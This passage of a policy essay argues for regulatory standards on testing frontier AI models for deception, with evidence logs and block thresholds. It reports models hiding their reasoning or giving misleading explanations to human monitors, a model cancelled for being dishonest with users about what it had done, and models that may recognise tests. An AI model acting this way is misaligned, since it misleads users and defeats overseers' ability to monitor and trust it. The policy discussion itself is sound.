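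Waiting to write a standard has a similar problem. The newsletter Hyperdimensional complained in June 2026 that the US government was already deciding which models companies could release, although nobody, including the government, seemed to know what a developer had to show. Its *What Should Be Done* expected the government to refuse every request until some standard existed. If officials will make these decisions anyway, a written standard at least lets a developer and its critics argue about the same requirements. OpenAI similarly says international rules can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

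The evidence may also get worse with time. *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, in Business Standard, reports that unnamed sources told Axios some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If that is correct, developers may lose one of their few current tools, reading a model's reasoning, while a regulator waits for a reliable test of deception.

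Poor measurements can still provide useful evidence of a problem. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, partly because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported this from an interview with the company's head of safety systems, which Mowshowitz quotes. The tests didn't have to measure deception perfectly to show that the model had got worse. A good score on the same tests would have been much weaker evidence, since a model might have recognised that it was being tested.

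A standard could therefore let failed tests block a model without treating passed tests as enough to approve it. Thresholds for blocking a run, like those in OpenAI's guidelines, fit this approach, though developers would have to avoid training the model on the tests. Most of the sample clause also works without any measure of deception, because a regulator can already check whether a log is complete, whether outsiders chose their own interviews and whether a manager signed for the remaining doubts.

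A pass mark is different, because it would require deciding how much evidence of honesty is enough, and no one can yet justify a number. A regulator could require the clause now without a pass mark, and forbid developers to advertise compliance as proof that a model is honest. Karnofsky might still call that premature for a small company, but the objection is much weaker for the few laboratories that already use their models on their own internal systems, since they already have most of the records.
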